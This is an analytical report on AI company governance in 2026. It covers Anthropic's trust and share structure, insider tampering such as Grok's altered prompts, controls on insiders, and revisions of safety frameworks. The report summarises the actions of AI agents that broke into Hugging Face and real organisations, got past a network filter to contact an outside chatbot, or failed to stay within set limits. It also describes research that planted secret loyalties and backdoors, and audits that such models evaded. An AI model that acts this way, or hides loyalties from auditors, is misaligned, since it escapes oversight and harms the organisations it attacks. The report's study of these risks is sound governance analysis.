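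Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the court did not rule on the merits of his claims. A nine-person advisory jury in Oakland reached that finding in about 90 minutes after a three-week trial, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. He argued that he grasped the extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct he complained about as early as 2021.

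Some testimony at the trial did address the underlying question. Two law professors said they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, partly because it had created value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk answered that nobody may "steal a charity", however much it is worth afterwards.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal there by his company xAI, but that appeal concerns a separate dispute over trade secrets.

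The case shows a weakness in relying on donors to defend a mission. OpenAI changed in steps over several years. A donor who sued after the first step might have had little harm to point to, and one who waited until the change was obvious risked missing the deadline to sue. Attorneys general can act earlier because they may review a restructuring before it happens. They obtained conditions from OpenAI that Musk's lawsuit did not.

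### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has investors, but instead of a nonprofit parent it has a trust that can elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and arrangements meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The trust's power to elect directors comes from a special class of shares, Class T, which pays nothing.

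According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees would also receive advance notice of some important board decisions. The trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim, unlike an ordinary trust, which serves particular people who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The right to enforce it belongs to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share for long enough.

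The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, is the chair, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, has joined, and Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, has left. In a statement Anthropic published, Robinson praised its leaders' commitment to safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees may be good at spotting a conflict of interest, but they would need help to judge whether a model's test results were alarming.

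By early October 2026, the trust's right to elect a majority of the board had not given it a working majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven seats. Ordinary stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but its fourth seat was empty. If the board split three to three, the chief executive had the deciding vote. The trust's directors could therefore have overruled Dario Amodei only by persuading one of the others.

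Stockholders may also be able to change the trust itself. Anthropic has said that this would take a large majority, and has described it as a safeguard needed because the trust is an experiment. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything they oppose. loops searched the company's charter and found no such override. The charter allows Class T shares to become ordinary shares only if the trust agrees. Any way of removing the trust without its consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published, so outsiders can't tell how large a majority it would take or whose votes would count.

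### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

In June 2026, before Anthropic had disclosed its terms for a listing, Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, relayed a warning from Harvard Law that public investors might gain power over the company's mission. The terms appeared on 26 October, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and they give most of that power to the founders instead. The listing itself was still pending in mid-November. The filing sets out five classes of stock:

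| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the total |
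| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them control its 50.1%, according to Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). The Amodeis would need the votes of two of the other five founders. The founders' financial interests are almost identical, since each held between 241 and 246 million Class A shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

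The trust's majority on the board also depends partly on the founders. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and other stockholders, among whom the founders have most of the votes, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but it exempts companies in which one holder can choose most of the board. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

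If the trustees wanted to stop a release that Dario Amodei insisted on, they couldn't order him to stop or dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would need four votes on the board. They could replace any of their own three directors who refused to help, but the fourth vote would have to come from the seventh director or one of those the founders had elected. The seventh director might therefore decide the outcome of a serious dispute. That director would be someone the founders had once found acceptable, and neither the trust nor the founders could remove him or her without the other's agreement.

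The listing also changes who could override the trust. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. If he is right, outside investors could not weaken the trust to raise the share price, but the people it is supposed to check could remove its restraints. The trust would then protect Anthropic's mission much better against pressure from investors than against the founders' own poor judgement or a staff whose wealth depended on the next release.

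The arrangement is meant to outlast the founders. Once most of them have left, the Class F share will disappear and directors will serve three-year terms. About a third will be up for election each year, which makes it hard for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. Anthropic has also warned investors that it may delay or give up profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. A stockholder who bought shares after reading that warning would find it harder to complain if the company did so.

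### Who could stop a release

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens Anthropic's founder shares to those that keep Zuckerberg in control of Meta and Musk in control of his companies. But unlike Zuckerberg, who can elect Meta's whole board, Anthropic's founders can elect only part of theirs. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk runs. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's management.

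| Developer | Who could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or the board by dismissing him | The two boards share most of their members, and the committee depends on staff for information |
| Anthropic, on the terms of its filing | Any four of the seven directors | The trust can fill only three seats without the founders' consent |
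| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, or Alphabet's board | Both have ordinary commercial duties, and Alphabet's two founders hold about half the votes |
| Meta | The board, formally | Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes and can replace the directors |
| xAI | SpaceX's board, formally | Musk controls SpaceX |

A chief executive with unchecked power can also stop a dangerous release. Zuckerberg could hold a model back indefinitely, even if Meta's other stockholders objected. The table covers the opposite case, in which the chief executive wants to go ahead and someone else sees a reason not to.

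### Whether a board could hold out next time

The pressures that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 remain, because no trust or foundation can make engineers stay or suppliers deliver. Anthropic's Class N shares keep its business partners out of board elections, but those partners still have contracts with the company. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company has about $131 billion in hand and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Directors who ordered a long pause would have to explain how the company would pay for computers it was no longer using to build new products.

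Boards might have more success delaying a release than dismissing a chief executive. When a board dismisses a popular chief executive, every employee has to take sides, and a rival can hire the whole team at once. Delaying one release keeps the leader and staff in place and preserves most of the company's value. OpenAI's safety committee may therefore find its power to halt a release easier to use than the old board found its power to dismiss Altman, even though dismissal seems the stronger power.

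Caputo believes that boards also need better information and people inside the company whom the chief executive cannot easily punish. He traces how a warning would have reached OpenAI's board in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a concern to the company's leaders and the board. If the group decided that a risk was not serious, it could recommend doing nothing. The board relied on this group, but the chief executive it was supposed to supervise appointed the members, after consulting the board, and nothing protected them from removal.

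Caputo proposes giving AI companies' safety teams protections like those that American law gives independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the bank does not depend on Congress for its budget. In an AI company, the safety teams would report directly to the board, which would approve appointments to them. Management could not remove their members at will, and a separate fund would pay them even if the company stopped growing.

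This addresses part of what went wrong in 2023. The directors complained that Altman had not been candid with them, and a source of information he did not control might have confirmed or disproved their suspicions before they acted. It would also have given them evidence to show the staff. The Hugging Face incident, in which early warnings did not reach the leaders who needed them, suggests that the problem has persisted since the board changed. But better information would not have stopped Microsoft from making its offer. Caputo doubts that such institutions would be enough, and he concedes that giving safety teams more independence would slow decisions and take money from other work.

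*The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that these bodies are weak because they are all internal to the company. It proposes an external board of five to seven people with a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board, or a petition from employees, could delay any deployment for 90 days while outsiders reviewed it, and the company could not dismiss the board's members or rewrite the contract alone. Staff who had doubts about a release could then act on them without resigning. The 90-day limit makes this power easier for a company to accept, but an executive could wait out the delay.

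McDonnell and Rozenshtein would let regulators appoint one or a few directors, though never a majority, so that the government had a voice on the board and knew what it was doing. Even a perfectly designed board can restrain only its own company, and it will hesitate to do so if rivals with ordinary boards gain from the delay. McDonnell and Rozenshtein therefore discuss requiring every AI developer to hold a federal charter, which a regulator could revoke if the company behaved dangerously. They also warn that unusual corporate structures might do harm by leading regulators to think less oversight is necessary.

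## Limits on who inside a company can direct or alter a model

Even if a board has full control of a company, one person inside it can change how its models behave. According to xAI, this happened to its chatbot Grok at least twice in 2025. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer attaches to every conversation) included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added this without asking anyone. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, bypassing its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's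 answers around the clock.

xAI did not name the person behind the May change, so outsiders can't tell whether a junior employee acted alone or someone senior gave the order. Either way, a few lines of text were enough to change what Grok told the public. The change came to light because it was clumsy and users could see the results.

Outsiders may be able to find subtler changes by comparing models. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a statistical test of whether one model's answers differ systematically from those of a reference group. The test requires no access to the company and no agreement on the correct answer, but it can't show who made a model unusual or why.

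A company can restore an altered prompt in minutes, but training is harder to undo because it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody can simply read these to see what has changed. An insider could also tamper with a model without controlling a whole training run. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They know of no court that has tested whether American computer-fraud law covers employees who subvert a model they are authorised to work on.

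### Controls on people with access

The simplest control is to require a second person's approval before anyone can change a prompt, training data or training code, or put a new model into use. This is meant to stop an insider from acting alone, but two people can still conspire, and the approval is a weak check if the second person works for the first. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. Forethought, whose report on AI-enabled coups contains the fullest list of such safeguards, therefore calls for controls that bind even the most senior people.

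Some abuses don't require changing a model. An executive might ask a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, to plan a secret campaign against the company's regulators. Forethought suggests letting staff use such models only through an interface that records what they do, or only with several people's permission. Reviewers who know each user's job would then look for patterns over many sessions, because a single request may look like ordinary lobbying or security work. The records have to be stored where no user, however senior, can edit them.

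Reviewing logs afterwards helps only if the abuser needs many answers from the model, since a reviewer will be too late to stop someone who needs only one. Companies also have a reason to keep fewer logs, since a court can order them to hand them over.

Separating teams makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model. In Forethought's example, one team writes the rules for the model's behaviour, another writes the code that turns those rules into training data, a third produces the data and a fourth trains the model. Someone on one team would find it much harder to corrupt the result than someone who could influence every stage. Banerjee and Aarne would also divide the work of filtering training data, so that no insider understands the whole process and knows how to get past the filters. They admit that this slows the work and could make the filters worse. It also gives more power to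 the few people who still understand the whole process.

A digital fingerprint can show whether someone has swapped or altered a finished model. The company runs the model's weights through a formula that produces a short code, stores the code in several safe places and regularly checks that the model in use still produces it. This doesn't work during training, when an insider would plant a secret loyalty, because the weights are supposed to change constantly. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a snapshot at every step, but that would probably take an impractical amount of storage. They also hope auditors will be able to repeat training runs exactly, which would take more research.

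The remaining safeguard is to share access to the most capable models, so that no small group has abilities that nobody else can match or check. Forethought proposes that access should depend on the ability. Employees and auditors would all have AI that is good at AI research, so that no one could build a secret loyalty into a model that is too sophisticated for the others to find. Hacking ability would go first to people defending important systems. Executives and the staff who do the final stages of training would not get it, because they are well placed to misuse it.

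### Checking that the controls are used

xAI already had a review process when someone got round it in May 2025. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that AI companies should have a team whose job is to find such weaknesses. Internal auditors, who are common in banks and other large companies, examine whether a company's controls are adequate and whether they work. They report to the board and are independent of senior management. At an AI company they might pick fifty recent changes to a model's prompt or training data and check that a second person really approved each one.

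Schuett thinks internal auditors would also give the board a more accurate picture of risk and give employees somewhere to take concerns. They would be separate from the safety teams Caputo wants to protect from management, and would check those teams' work too. But they can only recommend changes, so they depend on the board to act. Auditors trained in finance might miss a dangerous change to training code.

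Forethought proposes a more direct test, in which a team tries to break the company's rules under realistic conditions by gaining access to a helpful-only model or planting a secret loyalty in a model. If the team succeeds, the company learns which control failed before a real insider discovers it. The test would be most informative if the team could also pose as the chief executive and see whether anyone refused their orders.

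### Asking the model to refuse its maker

All these controls depend on people. AI companies can also train the model to refuse improper orders, even from the company. Soldiers and officials can refuse such orders, and the training is meant to keep that check in place if AI replaces them.

Anthropic has gone furthest in putting such a limit in writing. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes the passage on illegitimate power in Claude's constitution. The passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and it applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

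In late 2025, OpenAI promised in its equivalent document, the Model Spec, not to let anyone use its models to undermine people's autonomy or participation in civic life. It also ranked the document's most basic rules above any later instruction, including OpenAI's own. But the promise concerns what OpenAI will allow, whereas Anthropic says its model should refuse even Anthropic.

Publishing these rules lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer said it wanted. It also makes secretly changing the rules riskier, because the model's behaviour might then contradict the published text. But Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a tool for training the model, not a source of legal liability. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also states that it was written for general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully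 fit it, so an insider planning an abuse would look for one of those.

What counts as "illegitimate" is also a matter of judgement, and Anthropic wrote the guidance on how Claude should judge it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, prefer a standard that the developer does not control. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should serve their users only within the law and refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A chief executive could not rewrite the law, and courts already interpret it.

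The law leaves gaps, however. Forethought, which also recommends law-following AI, notes that planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so developers would have to prohibit it separately. A model may also have to act while the two sides in a dispute disagree about what the law requires. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, adds that current American law might allow the government to program military robots to obey the president. A law-following robot would then offer no protection until the law changed. Developers could train models both to obey the law and to refuse certain legal but dangerous requests, although every extra rule makes wrongful refusals more likely.

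Refusal by most AI systems might not be enough to prevent a coup. Davidson thinks one could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the coup's leader and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### Whether an audit would find a planted loyalty

A model that refuses improper requests in every test could still have a secret loyalty. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models and then searched for them, to study whether auditors would find such a loyalty.

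Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen to favour a particular politician. When a user with extreme views was considering violence or sabotage that would help this politician, the model was supposed to encourage it. If the act would have helped a different politician, or the user showed no sign of such views, the model was supposed to behave normally. The trained models encouraged the user in about 70% of the conversations where they were supposed to, and almost never in others.

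Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using five techniques that required only the ability to prompt them, which is known as black-box access. They asked the models about their loyalties directly, for example, or wrote the start of an answer and let the model finish it. They also varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
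|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also what sets the loyalty off | 0% |
| Also whom it serves, but not what sets it off | 17% |

An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better at these levels. When it knew whom the loyalty served and what triggered it, it got the model to show the behaviour in 40% to 50% of attempts. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts even before it was trained to be loyal, so such answers were weak evidence of trained loyalty.

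Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 conversations from a dataset in which one in eight was meant to plant the loyalty. It gave seven conversations its highest rating for concern, and five of those were planted. When only about 3% of the data was planted, it gave three conversations the highest rating, and one of those was planted. These are tiny samples, but correctly flagging one conversation could be enough to start an investigation. A more skilful attacker might still evade this check. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the planted data even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

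The detection rates may be low partly because the planted loyalty was narrow. It appeared less reliably in the automated auditor's conversations than in the researchers' own test conversations, and Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better training data could close that gap. A loyalty that appeared in a wider range of conversations might also be easier to detect.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviours. The researchers built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. When the agent could only chat with the models, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the best additional tool, which had another AI write many varied openings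 for the model to continue. For the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22%.

Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped with some of the easier models but not with the hardest. Sometimes they found useful evidence, but the agent failed to understand it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger investigators may do better. But allowing ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than those that develop in other ways.

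Human auditors did better in an earlier exercise described by Sheshadri and colleagues, where three of four teams found a hidden objective. The team that failed had only black-box access, according to Forethought. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally its training code, along with a full history of changes. Those records are useful only if the person who planted the loyalty could not alter them.

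### Removing the refusal

A developer can use further training to remove a model's refusals. Staff routinely fine-tune models, or give them a little extra training, and Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its published rules. A company could log all fine-tuning and automatically test each resulting model, but an insider might train the model to pass the tests.

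In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own ethical reasoning, because training is imperfect and people need to be able to correct a model whose values have gone wrong. Anthropic says this is not "blind obedience", and Claude may still refuse to take part in something unethical. But a model that accepts such correction also lets a dishonest insider remove its good values, unless it can tell that the insider has no authority to do so, and a chief executive would usually appear to have that authority.

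Anthropic can also rewrite the rule in Claude's constitution about refusing Anthropic. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz says he thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on extremely difficult questions.

A model's refusals protect against an insider who can use the model but cannot retrain it. If the insider can also retrain it, protection depends on second approvers, separate teams and records that nobody can alter. AI could eventually replace those approvers and teams, so Forethought wants different human teams to keep control of the separate stages of development even after AI can do all the work.

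Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards but thinks they would still reduce the risk. Some leaders would consider seizing power if an easy opportunity arose but might never look for one. Removing a control that has wide support and imposes little burden would also attract attention, especially if the board had to consent. Some safeguards can be placed outside the company's control. If a government's contract with an AI company required several people to approve any change to the models it bought, the chief executive could not waive that requirement alone.

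## Safety commitments that companies write for themselves

Frontier developers can change most of the safety rules they follow without another party's agreement, unlike the terms of a government contract. A company writes its own safety framework, publishes it and promises to follow it, but it can later publish a weaker one.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic introduced one of the first safety frameworks in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, deals with weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and AI that speeds up research so much that other dangers arrive early. For AI that could help people make known types of chemical or biological weapon, it works like this:

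1. The capability threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do. A model crosses this one if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
2. Anthropic's staff test the model and weigh the evidence. The company does not name the tests in advance, because it thinks the field is moving too fast. It publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months.
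3. A model over the threshold needs certain safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security to keep thieves from copying the model's weights.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
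5. The same two people propose any changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create the danger anyway. This check is useful because a company in a race can nearly always make that argument. In other cases, the two bodies meant to restrain the chief executive learn of his decision after he has made it.

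Outside review is required only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review, and it approves the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

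The threshold for automating research shows how much judgement these policies leave to the company. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if training normally became nine times more effective in a year, it would instead become 81 times more effective.

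In the autumn of 2026 METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This resembles the policy's threshold, but the threshold covers AI capabilities overall and compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether METR's estimate meets it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by the eve of its stock-market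 listing in November.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a simpler promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Its reason is the dilemma in the earlier payoff example, in which a developer that is careful alone falls behind its rivals. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise before keeping it had required the company to stop.

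The current policy promises a delay only in certain circumstances. It applies to models that cross the threshold for automating research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
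| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To delay as needed until it is at least as safe as they are |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation, even though that is when a firm promise would benefit the public most.

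Anthropic can reply that a company is more honest if it drops a promise it doesn't expect to keep. But Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is designed above all for flexibility.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company accepts that missing these goals would reflect poorly on it but does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for getting round its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it built an automated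 system, compared it with reward programmes run between April and September 2026, and met the goal almost three months early. To Anthropic's credit, the goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it, but Anthropic also set the goal, measured the result and declared success itself.

### Whether all three leading developers have backed away

The advocacy group ARI claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments". The paper gives no examples, so readers would have to check the claim against the companies' own documents and conduct.

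Anthropic's documents support this, and the February rewrite is only the largest example. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and failed to design the tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Anthropic deserves credit for the list, because few outsiders could have discovered the lapses. But it responded to some of them by making the rules easier to meet. The next version of the policy doubled the time between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

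On 14 May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its next level of security to withstand any sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that level to a model for the first time. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that only a few employees would be able to steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but because of the timing, Anthropic never had to meet the stricter standard.

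A threshold for AI research also moved when models came close to it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced that threshold, which concerned entry-level research work, with one that concerns all of the company's researchers or a doubling of progress. The effect on safety is mixed, because crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, a subject it now covers in its regular Risk Reports.

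The case against OpenAI is weaker. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI would decide whether these conditions were met. The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its rules but does not show that it has done so. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers and left it to OpenAI's other policies.

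Google's best-known lapse was its delay in publishing the model card, its equivalent of a system card, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card came out about three weeks after Google made the model available to the public in March 2025. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would report on the safety of significant new models, but that promise had no deadline, so the delay was closer to a workaround than a clear breach. ARI's wording is broad enough to cover all three companies, but only Anthropic gave up a central promise.

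### Scoring companies against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt so far to score companies on the 2023 White House commitments. It covers the 16 companies that signed them in 2023 and 2024, and divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

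The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some of the companies barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether a company had done something because of its promise or would have done it anyway.

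A high score doesn't prove much either. OpenAI scored highest, but its agents broke into Hugging Face a year and a half after the study's evidence ended. The study's clearest finding is that many of the commitments were vague and nobody had arranged to monitor them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them, fit the company that makes them and require it to report what it has done.

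The *AI Safety Index* grades a company's practices, whether or not the company has promised them. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, but a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control.

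### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed valuable work, which one would not expect from a simple reading of their incentives. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's decisions in September.

| Month | What the company stopped | What led to it | How it ended, or would end |
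|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack | The pause lasted two weeks, and the large run began on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk training | It had found that Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests | The training pause lasted several weeks |
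| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it | OpenAI dropped the October date |
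| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model | It wanted better security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay | It planned to start in January, or later if it was still dissatisfied |

The companies made all these decisions themselves, and outsiders could confirm very little. Outsiders can see that a model is not on sale, but they cannot see whether a training run has been paused. Even the reasons were sometimes unclear. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, while the company's report linked it to the chatbot incident. The public learned from the Wall Street Journal why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders with access to internal data could check such claims, and both companies have promised to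 admit embedded evaluators.

The frameworks seem to have played only a small part. OpenAI's came closest to working as designed. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest danger level, in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In September it confirmed the Critical rating and limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic's November delay, by contrast, went beyond what its policy required. The delay is good evidence of the company's intentions at the time, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy or held the company to it.

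Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose almost 16% on the day he announced the delay, although a single day's price can move for many reasons. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones.

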